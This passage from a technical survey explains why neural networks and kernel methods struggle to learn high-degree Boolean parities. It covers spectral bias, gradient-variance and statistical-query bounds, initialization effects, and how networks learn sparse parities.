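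Even and odd degrees need separate treatment, for example in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. The ReLU of a number z equals z/2 + |z|/2. Without a bias, z is a weighted sum of the input bits, so z/2 has only degree-1 terms. Flipping every input bit leaves |z|/2 unchanged but reverses the sign of every odd-degree parity, so |z|/2 contains only even-degree terms. Hidden units without biases, and any weighted sum of them, therefore have zero energy at degrees 3, 5, 7 and so on.

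This argument holds for any width and any weights, so training can't remove the limit. Such a network can never represent the parity of three bits. On the majority of five bits, its mean squared error can't go below 30%, which is the majority function's energy at degrees 3 and 5.

Adding biases removes the restriction. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that k ReLU units with biases are enough for the parity of k bits, one fewer than in Shoshani and Shamir's construction. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) note in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* that the missing odd degrees return if the ReLU's threshold moves away from zero. Writing the inputs as 0 and 1 has a similar effect because it amounts to adding a bias in the first layer. A second hidden layer also removes the restriction because it applies the ReLU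 to mixtures of odd and even terms.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for a bias before anyone had calculated these eigenvalues. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), they drew random networks and counted the functions the networks computed. Each network had seven inputs with values 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one output, which they converted to a bit. There are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven bits, or about $3\times10^{38}$. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats.

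In samples of between ten million and ten billion networks, some functions appeared repeatedly, and a function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If this law held for all $2^{128}$ functions, the most common function would be about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest, but the samples cover only a small part of that range. The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their lists of outputs compress well. Frequency also correlated with the length of a function's shortest Boolean formula and with two measures of sensitivity to input changes.

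Changing the weight distribution made little difference, and Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that the bias is intrinsic to deep networks and the main reason they generalize. But all the networks in this experiment used ReLUs.

Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with inputs of ±1 and 10,000 random networks per setting. They also tried erf, an S-shaped activation function that rises from −1 to 1. With ReLUs, more than 10% of the networks computed the same function. With erf, repeats became rarer as the variance of the weights increased, and at the largest variance tested, no two networks computed the same function. The results were much the same with inputs of 0 and 1.

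The CK explains the difference. In the ReLU networks, the constant term had more than 80% of the expected energy. A typical random network was therefore almost constant, and converting its output to a bit removed most of the remaining variation. In the erf networks without biases, flipping every input bit flips the sign of the output, so there was no constant term and all the energy was at odd degrees. At low weight variance, most of it was at degree 1.

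Counting repeats is therefore a crude test for low-degree bias, which the eigenvalues measure directly. A random weighted sum of seven bits has only degree-1 terms, but its sign can be one of very many functions, so repeats are much less common than among nearly constant networks.

They also show that the bias toward low degrees can disappear. In an erf network with 32 layers, large weights and no bias terms, all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal. The network's outputs on two inputs are almost unrelated unless the inputs are identical or exact opposites, so Φ is close to zero except at c = 1 and c = −1, and the eigenvalue formula gives the same number for every odd degree. When the output is converted to a bit, every function that reverses when all its inputs flip is equally likely. The full parity of seven bits is one of these functions, so it is as likely as any single bit.

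Low-degree bias at initialization therefore depends on the activation, the weights and the depth. It also depends on the number of inputs, n, which is small here. By the limit theorem, the ratio of a given network's degree-3 eigenvalue to its degree-1 eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/n², so keeping the spectrum flat with more inputs would require even greater depth or larger weights.

### Depth and training all layers

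To compare architectures, Yang and Salman use the fractional variance, which is the share of the kernel's total that belongs to each degree:

$$\text{fractional variance at degree }k=\frac{\binom nk\mu_k}{\sum_i\binom ni\mu_i}.$$

For the CK, this is the expected share of a random network's energy at degree k. The table gives the values, calculated from Yang and Salman's formulas, for ReLU networks without biases in the limit of many input bits.

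| Degree | One hidden layer, CK | One hidden layer, NTK | Two hidden layers, CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 16% | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 and above | 0.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% |

Training every layer moves weight towards higher degrees. The NTK of a one-hidden-layer network is its CK plus a term from training the first layer. That term contains an extra factor of c, which raises every power of c in its series by one. Yang and Salman found the same tendency across many settings. The higher the degree, the more often the NTK had a larger share of its weight there than the CK did.

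A second hidden layer adds energy at degree 3 but also makes the constant term larger. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that in infinitely wide networks, extra ReLU layers lower the expected entropy of the random function, so one of the two output values becomes more dominant. The larger constant term fits this result. More depth therefore helps with a given degree only up to a point. Yang and Salman calculated the fractional variances for 128 input bits and depths from 1 to 128, and found that each degree has a best depth, which increases with the degree. With erf, even and odd degrees follow separate trends.

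Experiments tested these predictions by training ReLU networks with 1,000 units per layer on 128-bit inputs. Each target was a sum of ten random parities of the same degree. Each run used 100,000 batches of 1,000 fresh examples, so the results can't be explained by a fixed sample that failed to determine the target. The best depth increased with degree up to degree 3, as predicted. Above degree 3, the loss was high at every depth.

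In a wider comparison covering degrees up to 6 and both activations, training only the last layer was meaningfully better than training all layers only when the target was constant. Fractional variance did not predict this pattern exactly. For some erf networks, the CK had the larger fractional variance at a given degree, yet training all layers still worked at least as well. Yang and Salman call fractional variance a rough indicator, and their plots show no precise relation between it and the loss.

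### How many examples each degree needs

The learning speeds above assume training on the whole cube. A wide network trained on only m examples has a second limit, which longer training cannot remove.

Mei and colleagues prove a sharp version of this limit for random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained. Suppose the number of examples m lies between $n^k$ and $n^{k+1}$, with some margin on each side, and the model has many more hidden units than examples. As n grows, the model learns the part of the target up to degree k and outputs roughly zero for the rest, so its test error approaches the target's energy above degree k. The same holds for regression with the full kernel, and no other method based on that kernel achieves a lower error.

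For 30 input bits, 10,000 examples fall between 30² = 900 and 30³ = 27,000, so the theorem suggests that a kernel can learn terms of degrees 1 and 2 but will do no better than outputting zero on a parity of three bits. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so these thresholds are only a guide at 30 bits. The same thresholds apply to the number of hidden units, which determines the degrees the model can learn when there are far fewer units than examples.

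The examples contain enough information to identify the parity, since Gaussian elimination can recover it from them. But a kernel gives every parity of the same degree the same eigenvalue, so it cannot learn one parity of degree $k$ without learning the others equally well, and there are about $n^k/k!$ of them.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of a function as the average product of the function and the kernel's prediction after training on that function's values. For a parity, learnability is the coefficient that the kernel learns when the true coefficient is 1. The paper proves that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly m, the number of training examples, or to less than m if the regression penalizes large weights. A better kernel can only redistribute this total among the functions.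 In a small test with ten points on a circle, the learnabilities added up to m exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks trained by gradient descent.

By symmetry, all parities of k bits on the cube have the same expected learnability, which is at most the number of training examples, m, divided by the number of such parities. There are about 155 million parities of 15 bits among 30, so with a million examples each has an expected learnability of at most 0.0065. By another of their results, the mean squared error is then at least 0.987, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

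This count fails for the full parity, because it is the only parity of its degree. But the weak spectral simplicity theorem fills the gap. The full parity has the smallest eigenvalue, or ties for it, among the $2^{n-1}$ parities whose degrees are even or odd as n is. Simon and colleagues estimate learnability as

$$\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\kappa},$$

where κ is a positive number that makes the total equal m. A smaller eigenvalue therefore means lower learnability, so the full parity can have at most $m/2^{n-1}$. For 30 bits and a million examples, that is about 0.002. The theorem is weak as a statement about random networks, but it is enough to rule out learning the full parity with any kernel of this type unless the sample covers a sizeable part of the cube.

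The same formula gives a rough comparison with the ten-bit experiment. For the exponential kernel with n = 10 and m = 200, κ is about 0.00035, and the expected learned coefficients are:

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected coefficient (true value 1) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

These values are for unlimited training, so the shortfall at degrees 4 and 5 comes entirely from the lack of data. The network of Gorji and colleagues followed much the same pattern. This match shows that ordinary low-degree bias and 200 examples are enough to produce such a result, but not that the network behaved like a kernel, since it had several narrow layers and a different optimizer.

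### When the weights move

The kernel results assume that the features do not change during training. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the weights do. A kernel that initially treats all bits alike can then become more sensitive to the bits that matter for the target, which is how some networks learn sparse parities from fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs.

A changing kernel can also strengthen the bias. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose inputs were points on a circle, where waves of different frequencies play the role of parities. While the kernel stayed fixed, the infinite-width theory was accurate at low frequencies. Its error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width, and likewise with the number of samples. The theory failed once the kernel could change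 during training. Narrow networks then strengthened the lowest frequencies, which gave them a lower loss than the fixed kernel allowed and a stronger low-frequency bias.

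## Why the gradient carries almost no trace of a high-degree parity

A fixed kernel learns high-degree parities slowly because its features never change. Ordinary training does change a network's features, but it uses only the gradient, which is nearly the same for most of the high-degree parities that could have produced the labels.

### The signal from an unknown parity

Suppose someone picks a parity $\chi_S$ at random from N candidates and labels the data with it. The network computes f, and the loss is half the mean squared error over the whole cube. Write $g_j=\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ for the effect of weight j on the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is then

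$$\text{average of }f\,g_j\;-\;\text{average of }\chi_S\,g_j.$$

Only the second average depends on the target, and it is the Fourier coefficient of $g_j$ on S. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients of $g_j$ over all parities add up to its mean square. Their average over the N candidates is therefore at most that mean square divided by N. Adding up over the weights gives a bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved for any set of orthogonal targets:

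$$\text{variance of the gradient across candidates}\le\frac{G^2}{N},\qquad G^2=\sum_j\text{average of }g_j^2.$$

G is the typical length of the gradient of the network's output on a single input, and it sets the scale of the bound. The proof assumes only that the network is differentiable, so the bound holds at any depth or width. It also holds for losses that depend on the product of label and output, such as the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf)$. Since labels are ±1, the gradient of such a loss splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part proportional to it.

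For n = 30 and k = 15 there are 155,117,520 candidate parities. The square root of that number is about 12,455, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target is typically about 1/12,000 of G. Single-precision arithmetic rounds to about one part in 17 million, so rounding alone would not hide this signal.

Sampling noise does hide the signal. With the correlation loss, the gradient from a batch of B random examples differs from the true average by about $G/\sqrt B$. For a batch of 64, that is an eighth of G, or about 1,500 times the signal. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal only when the batch has as many examples as there are candidates, about 155 million. At n = 60 and k = 30, the signal is one part in 340 million, which is also below the rounding error.

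Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities, using one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs and the hinge loss. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance for as long as they trained. A random subset of 30 bits contains 15 of them on average, so these targets are close to the worked example.

The bound assumes an average over the whole cube. On a training set of m random examples, the average product of two different parities is about $1/\sqrt m$ in size instead of exactly zero. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the argument to this case by showing that, with high probability, all the candidate parities are nearly orthogonal on the sample.

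*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the bound to any random target whose values at two different inputs are almost independent. The extended bound weakens as the input distribution concentrates on fewer points, so it does not rule out a usable signal under such distributions.

### Statistical queries

The variance bound describes the gradient at one setting of the weights. Training passes through many settings and could in principle gain a little information at each. The statistical query framework, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998, bounds the total information.

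In this framework the learner submits queries to an oracle instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, where q takes values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle returns some number within τ of the true average of q. Any learner that works this way is an SQ algorithm. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains that averaging q over about $1/\tau^2$ random examples is equally accurate. Gradient descent fits the framework if we treat the derivative for each weight as one query.

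A counting argument shows why parities are hard. The label is ±1, so any query reduces to a part that ignores the label and the correlation of the label with some function h(x). By Parseval's identity, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation of τ or more with h. For all the other candidates the oracle may answer as if the correlation were zero. One such answer therefore rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, and a learner that makes T queries needs roughly

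$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\ge\binom nk.$$

For fixed k, the right-hand side grows as $n^k$, matching the form of the bound in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Since each answer is equivalent to about $1/\tau^2$ examples, the learner does little better than checking the candidates one at a time. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a variant of gradient descent nearly reaches the bound when k is small.

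For a network with 10,000 weights and a batch of 100, τ is about 0.1, so each query can rule out 100 candidates and each step can rule out a million. For n = 30 and k = 15, the bound excludes success only in the first 155 steps. For n = 100 and k = 50, there are about $10^{29}$ candidates, and the same calculation gives $10^{23}$ steps. Counting queries therefore explains why large parities are infeasible to learn, but the bound is far too weak to explain the failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed.

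The oracle is also harsher than real training because it may return the least helpful answer within the tolerance, whereas sampling noise is not adversarial. Reyzin describes a version of the bound for actual averages over random samples. Even then, the total number of examples must be at least proportional to the number of orthogonal candidates.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which is not an SQ algorithm. But Gaussian elimination works only if every label is correct. Kearns proved that any efficient SQ algorithm can be adapted to tolerate randomly flipped labels. The best general method that Reyzin cites for learning parities from noisy labels takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, barely better than exponential.

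### One fixed target

All these arguments depend on having many candidate parities, so they do not apply when there is only one. With N = 1 the variance bound becomes G², which is no restriction. An SQ algorithm can learn the full parity without any queries by always returning it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that their result does not cover a parity known in advance.

For many fixed targets, symmetry fills the gap. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, measure the difficulty of a random target by its cross-predictability:

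$$\text{average over }F,F'\text{ of }\big(\text{average over }x\text{ of }F(x)F'(x)\big)^2,$$

where F and F′ are two independent draws of the target. Two random k-bit parities are either identical or orthogonal, so their cross-predictability is the probability of drawing the same one twice, $1/\binom nk$. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent with a little added noise fails whenever the cross-predictability falls faster than any power of n. The noise can be exponentially small.

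In a fully connected network with independent random initial weights, no input bit has a special role. The network is therefore exactly as likely to learn the parity of the first 15 bits as the parity of any other 15. If training fails on a random choice of 15 bits, it also fails on the first 15.

This reasoning applies to a single fixed parity only if reordering the bits can turn it into many other parities. On 30 bits there are 155 million parities of degree 15, but only 435 of degree 28, 30 of degree 29 and one of degree 30. By this count, the hardest parities should be those with degrees near 15, and the parity of all 30 bits should be trivial.

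Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs on images of 13 × 13 grids in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares, which is the parity of all 169 bits. After training on 1,000 images, the network classified those images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination can solve this problem with fewer than 200 examples.

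### Threshold functions with Gaussian weights

Shoshani and Shamir explain the failure on fixed parities by looking at the form of the gradient. Consider a hidden unit with input weights w, bias b and output weight u. Under the correlation loss, the derivative with respect to input weight $w_i$ is −u times

$$\text{average over }x\text{ of }\;\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[w\cdot x+b>0],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_i$ removes bit i from S if it is there and adds it if it is not. The derivative is therefore a Fourier coefficient of a threshold function, at degree k − 1 or k + 1. The gradient can only be large if threshold functions have large coefficients at high degree.

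For Gaussian weights, the threshold function's coefficient on a large set of bits is typically small. Shoshani and Shamir prove that if w has independent Gaussian entries and b = 0, the coefficient on any set S of k ≥ 2 bits, including the set of all bits, has mean square less than $6e^{-k/4}$. A similar bound holds for nonzero b.

The proof rewrites the squared coefficient as an average over two independent inputs x and y. The unit is active on both for a fraction

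$$\frac{\pi-\arccos c}{2\pi},\qquad c=\frac{x\cdot y}{n}$$

of all Gaussian weight vectors. This is a kernel like those of the previous section, and the mean squared coefficient is its eigenvalue at degree k. Expand the kernel in powers of c. The power $c^j$ is a sum of products of at most j of the values $x_iy_i$, and each product averages to zero against the parity unless it contains every bit of S. All the powers below k therefore drop out, and what remains is exponentially small.

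The bound is quite loose. For the full parity of 31 bits it gives 0.0026, but Yang and Salman's ordering of eigenvalues, which also applies to this kernel, gives a much smaller figure. The $2^{30}$ odd-degree parities have a total energy of 1/4, and none has a smaller eigenvalue than the full parity, so the full parity's mean squared coefficient is at most $2^{-32}$ and its typical coefficient is at most about 0.000015.

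### From a small gradient to failed training

A gradient that is small for most weights could still lead training toward the rare weights where it is large. For example, if w equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, some derivatives are only polynomially small. To rule out training being led to such weights, Shoshani and Shamir add Gaussian noise to every step and compare two versions of training.

The comparison version replaces any gradient shorter than $e^{-k/18}$ with zero. The added noise almost completely masks this change, so the two versions produce nearly the same distribution of weights. The comparison version is a pure random walk as long as it avoids the regions with large gradients. Its position at each step is Gaussian, so the bound on the coefficients applies again and implies that the walk rarely enters those regions. A random walk of the weights does not find a parity, so the true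 run almost certainly ends with a loss within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero, while a network that computes the parity has a loss of −1.

The theorem has demanding conditions. With σ as the standard deviation of the initial weights, it requires

$$k\ge72\ln(6\times\text{width}\times n\times\sigma),$$

along with a similar condition that involves the number of steps. If width times n is a million and σ = 1, the first condition requires k to be at least 1,124. Training for 1,000 steps raises the requirement to about 1,600. At 30 bits, the condition fails for any σ above 0.01, even for a network with one hidden unit, so the theorem accounts for the exponential growth in difficulty but not for the failure at that size.

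The added noise is also far larger than any in practical training. At each step it has the same standard deviation as the initial weights, so after 100 steps the noise alone makes the weights about ten times their initial size.

Under the correlation loss, the gradient has no error term containing the network's output, and the weights keep an almost symmetric distribution. With the squared error, the hidden units interact and the symmetry can break. For that loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove failure only for a single ReLU. One ReLU can't compute a parity, but for even k ≥ 4 suitable weights would reduce the mean squared error to $1-1/(8k^2)$, whereas training leaves it exponentially close to 1. They conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad class of networks, but leave open the cases of squared error with a full hidden layer and ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

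### Gradient alignment

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, reach a similar conclusion with much weaker noise. They define the gradient alignment of a target as the mean squared distance, over random initial weights, between the loss gradient with the target's labels and the loss gradient with coin-toss labels. For a parity and the correlation loss, the squared distance is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the $g_j$ on S. Gradient alignment is therefore the NTK eigenvalue for that parity, averaged over the random weights.

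In the kernel theory this eigenvalue sets the speed of learning, but only if the kernel stays fixed. Abbe and colleagues show that it also limits networks whose features can change. Suppose that the alignment is at most ε at initialization and stays so when Gaussian noise perturbs the weights. After T steps with noise of size τ, the accuracy is then at most

$$\frac12+\frac{T\sqrt\varepsilon}{2\tau}.$$

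If ε is $10^{-10}$ and τ is 0.01, for example, the accuracy can't exceed 55% within the first 100 steps. The proof compares this run with one trained on random labels. As long as the alignment stays small throughout the random-label run, noise hides the difference between the two.

For two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights, the alignment is exponentially small for every parity of at least n/2 bits. A network of polynomial width trained for a polynomial number of steps therefore beats guessing by at most an exponentially small margin. The constants in the exponents are unspecified, so this theorem also does not give a number of bits at which training should start to fail.

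The accuracy bound again requires the correlation loss, but numerical tests with the hinge loss, a single ReLU and up to 40 bits suggest that this requirement may not be essential. The alignment for Gaussian weights was very small in these tests too, and a few steps of training on random labels did not increase it.

### Weights of exactly +1 or −1

A small change to the initial weights makes the full parity easy to learn. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns it perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each first-layer weight starts as +1 or −1 with equal probability (Rademacher initialization).

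With weights of ±1 and an odd number of bits $n$, a threshold unit without bias computes the majority of the products $w_ix_i$. Reversing the sign of an input bit changes the signs of some of majority's coefficients but not their sizes. Majority's coefficient on the full parity is as large as its coefficient on a single bit, and shrinks only as about $0.8/\sqrt n$. For 31 bits its size is 0.144. A threshold unit outputs 0 or 1 instead of ±1, which halves this to 0.072, more than 4,700 times the largest typical value for Gaussian weights.

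Counting disagreements shows where the difference comes from. Let q be the number of positions in which x and w differ. Then

$$w\cdot x=n-2q\qquad\text{and}\qquad\chi(x)\chi(w)=(-1)^q,$$

where χ is the full parity. The unit's input therefore determines q, which is exactly the number that matters for the parity. When we average the unit's output times the parity, the terms for successive values of q alternate in sign and mostly cancel. They don't cancel completely near the unit's threshold, at q = n/2, where the output bends and the most inputs lie. With Gaussian weights, w·x does not determine q. Inputs of both parities lie close together on each side of the threshold, and the cancellation is almost complete.

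The network can then learn in a single gradient step. Suppose that n is even, the biases are zero, the output weights start at zero, and only the output weights train. The average of $\chi(x)[w\cdot x]_+$ over all inputs is χ(w)Δ, where Δ is about $0.4/\sqrt n$ in size. With the correlation loss and step size η, each output weight moves from zero to ηΔχ(w), and the network becomes

$$N(x)=\eta\Delta\sum_w\chi(w)\,[w\cdot x]_+,$$

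where the sum runs over the hidden units. The roles of w and x in this formula are symmetric, so the average of $\chi(w)[w\cdot x]_+$ over random w is χ(x)Δ. Each hidden unit therefore contributes ηΔ²χ(x) on average. With enough units, the random variation averages out and the sign of the output is the parity of x, for every input.

The proof needs on the order of $n^4$ ReLUs, or $n^2$ if their outputs are capped at 5. In experiments that trained only the output layer, about $n^2$ units were enough with the cap but not without it. Abbe and colleagues suspect that $n^3$ or $n^{3.5}$ would be enough. They also prove that the method works for parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, though the required width increases with that number.

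Since only the last layer trains, this is a random-features model. The earlier result that such models cannot learn the full parity from a small sample does not apply here, because it relied on Yang and Salman's ordering of the eigenvalues, which assumes Gaussian weights. With ±1 weights the ordering can fail. For example, the majority of five bits has a larger coefficient at degree 5 than at degree 3, so the eigenvalue of a random threshold unit is also larger at degree 5.

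### Slightly different weights

Abbe and colleagues then tested how much the result depends on the exact initial weights. They trained networks with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLUs on the full parity of 50 bits, using the hinge loss, batches of 64 and seven random seeds per setting. They trained all the layers and rescaled each set of initial weights to keep the variance the same.

| Initial weights, before rescaling | Full parity of 50 bits |
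|---|---|
| Exactly ±1 | Learned |
| ±1 plus Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 or 0.2 | Some learning, less at higher σ |
| ±1 plus uniform noise, σ = 0.1 | Learned |
| ±1 plus uniform noise, σ = 1 | Not learned |
| ±1 with a fifth, a third or half of the weights set to 0 | Not learned |
| −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability | Not learned |

The pattern was similar with fresh examples at every step, with a fixed training set, and with a two-layer network trained on the squared error. With 100 to 200 bits, the network no longer learned even at σ = 0.1 or 0.2.

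The number of disagreements, q, explains these results fairly well. A unit with a zero weight ignores that bit, so its output has no correlation with the full parity. If each weight has a one-in-three chance of being zero, the chance that a unit uses all 50 bits is about two in a billion. With weights of ±1 and ±2, w·x no longer determines q. Flipping one bit with weight 2 can change w·x by as much as flipping two bits with weight 1, but only the single flip changes the parity.

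Gaussian noise blurs the count more gradually. It changes w·x by about $\sigma\sqrt n$, while neighbouring values of q are 2 apart on the same scale. For 50 bits and σ = 0.1, the blur is about 0.7. This suggests that learning stops when σ is near $1/\sqrt n$, though the estimate ignores the network's width and the length of training. Abbe and colleagues prove success when σ is at most a constant divided by n, and failure when σ is above some constant that doesn't depend on n, which leaves a wide gap around that estimate.

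The initial weights made no significant difference for parities of three or five bits among 50. The hard part there is finding the relevant bits, and weights of ±1 don't help with that. Rademacher initialization therefore helps with parities of nearly all the bits but doesn't remove low-degree bias in general.

### Flat paths without bad minima

Training can also fail by getting stuck in a local minimum, where the loss is too high but every small change increases it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even when the loss has no such minima.

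Tree tensor networks are simpler than ordinary neural networks. The input bits enter at the leaves of a tree, and each node combines the vectors it receives by a map that is linear in each of them separately. Such a network can compute the full parity by taking the exclusive-or of two values at every node. The same hardness result holds for these networks as for ordinary ones, because they can represent all the parities and the SQ bound applies.

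Furman and colleagues prove that if the tree can represent the target, every imperfect setting of the weights has a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They also prove that a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest possible norm for the function they compute. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this minimal-norm property if the initial weights have it.

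However, the paths can be extremely flat. Take the full parity of n bits, where n is a power of two, and set every entry of every node to 1/2. The network then ignores its input and gives equal weight to both answers. This point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but nearby weights give a lower loss. Moving the weights by a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$. For 32 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times $10^{-17}$.

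The exponent is large because the full parity depends on every bit. There are n/2 leaves with two bits each, and at the saddle none of their outputs depend on their inputs. The final output has no correlation with the parity until every leaf has changed, and that correlation then includes a small factor from each leaf. If the target has low-degree terms, changing a few leaves at a time can reduce the loss.

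This gives a geometric picture of a vanishing gradient, but for a different kind of model. The result describes one saddle point and does not show that training from random weights passes near it. Furman and colleagues only suggest that such saddles may cause the difficulty. They also show that the guarantee about local minima can fail if its assumptions are relaxed.

### Networks that carry out an algorithm

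None of these results shows that every form of gradient training must fail. Abbe and Sandon show that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if the initial weights are chosen carefully, and that choosing them doesn't require knowing the target parity. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a small variance across targets is strong evidence of difficulty but does not by itself prove that stochastic gradient descent fails.

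The loophole is that the gradient on a single example can carry information that is nearly absent from the average over the cube. With a batch of one and the correlation loss, the gradient is −y times the gradient of the network's output on x, so the sign of the update reveals the label exactly. A suitably designed network can store the examples in its weights and then emulate an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination.

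Randomly initialized networks have no such wiring, and averaging over large batches removes the information. Abbe and Sandon show that, for gradient descent on the average loss, exponentially small noise prevents any polynomial-size network from learning a random parity, whatever its initial weights.

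## How networks learn sparse parities and staircase functions

The gradient contains almost no information about a parity of 15 bits among 30, but a measurable amount about a parity of two, three or four. A network whose weights change during training can accumulate this weak signal over many steps until it finds the right bits. The time this takes grows quickly with k, the number of bits in the parity, but can be much shorter if the target also contains smaller parities that let the network find some of the bits earlier.

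### The Fourier gap

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues use a single hidden unit to explain how the gradient singles out the relevant bits. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for each input weight is, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the unit's threshold function f, at degree k − 1 for bits in S and at degree k + 1 for the others. The function f has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

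$$|\hat f(S\setminus\{i\})|\ \ge\ |\hat f(S\cup\{j\})|+\gamma$$

for every i in S and every j outside it. The relevant weights then receive a visibly larger gradient than the rest.

Suppose the input has five bits, the target is the parity $x_1x_2$, and a unit's weights all equal 1. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1, so the coefficients of f are half of majority's. The gradient has size 3/16 for the first two weights and 1/16 for the other three, a gap of 1/8, and the two groups have opposite signs. If the output weight is 1, a step of size η moves the first two weights to 1 + 3η/16 and the others to 1 − η/16. The unit can't compute the parity by itself, but its weights are now larger on the two bits that determine the parity.

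Without a bias, the same unit would get no signal from a parity of three bits, because majority's coefficients at degrees 2 and 4 are zero.

The gap shrinks as n or k grows. With 31 bits and k = 2, it is about 0.07, and a batch of about 100 examples reduces the sampling noise in the gradient to that size. With k = 4, the gap is about 0.0022, and the batch must have about 100,000 examples. Adding two bits to the parity therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about n². In general, the gap for all-ones weights is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so finding the bits takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, times a logarithmic factor.

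Barak and colleagues turn this into a full proof of learning for even k, using a ReLU network with roughly $2^k$ hidden units, starting weights of ±1 and batches of about $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, one step reveals the relevant bits. The proof does not cover Gaussian or uniform starting weights, but in exact calculations with 15 bits, a fair share of random draws of such weights had gaps comparable to majority's.

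### Plateaus and sudden success

The experiments in the same paper cover many settings that the proof does not. They use inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, parities of two, three and four bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of initial weights and three losses. The fifteen architecture settings include ordinary ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, networks with a single unit and a zigzag or sine activation, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Every training step used fresh examples.

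A configuration counted as successful if, at the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Every configuration passed, though transformers and networks with only k hidden units needed batches of 16 or more. Because the criterion is lenient, this result shows that these networks can find sparse parities, but not that any given run will. With large enough batches, however, training was very reliable.

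In almost every setting, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then dropped rapidly. A simplified version of the multiplying network shows how steady progress can produce such a jump. Divide the inputs into k groups with one relevant bit in each, take a weighted sum of each group, and multiply the sums. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, it has the size of the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal, and their common value v grows at the rate

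$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^{k-1}.$$

For k = 4 the solution is $v=1/\sqrt{1-2t}$, which becomes infinite at t = 1/2. With 100 bits in each group, the 99 irrelevant weights drown out the relevant one until v is close to 10. The approximate accuracy is then:

| Share of the time elapsed | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant weight v | 1.4 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.7% | 61% | 99.7% |

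The relevant weights grow from the first moment, but the accuracy hardly changes until the last few percent of the run.

### Evidence against random search

Blind search could also explain success within 100,000 steps. The largest problem, four bits among 30, has only 27,405 candidate parities, so a network that tried them at random could find the right one in time. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this explanation.

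Training times don't fit a random search. In a million trials, none finished near the start, whereas about 7% would finish within a tenth of the median time if each step tested one random candidate. Finishing times also depended strongly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw afterwards. In a random search, they would depend on the luck of each new draw. On a three-bit parity among 40 bits, extra width stopped reducing the training time beyond a certain point, although a search running in many hidden units at once should speed up in proportion to their number.

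Direct measurements show that networks make progress during the plateau. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rises steadily while the loss is flat, and it distinguishes runs on parity labels from runs on noise. In networks with a single sine unit, the Fourier gap grew during training.

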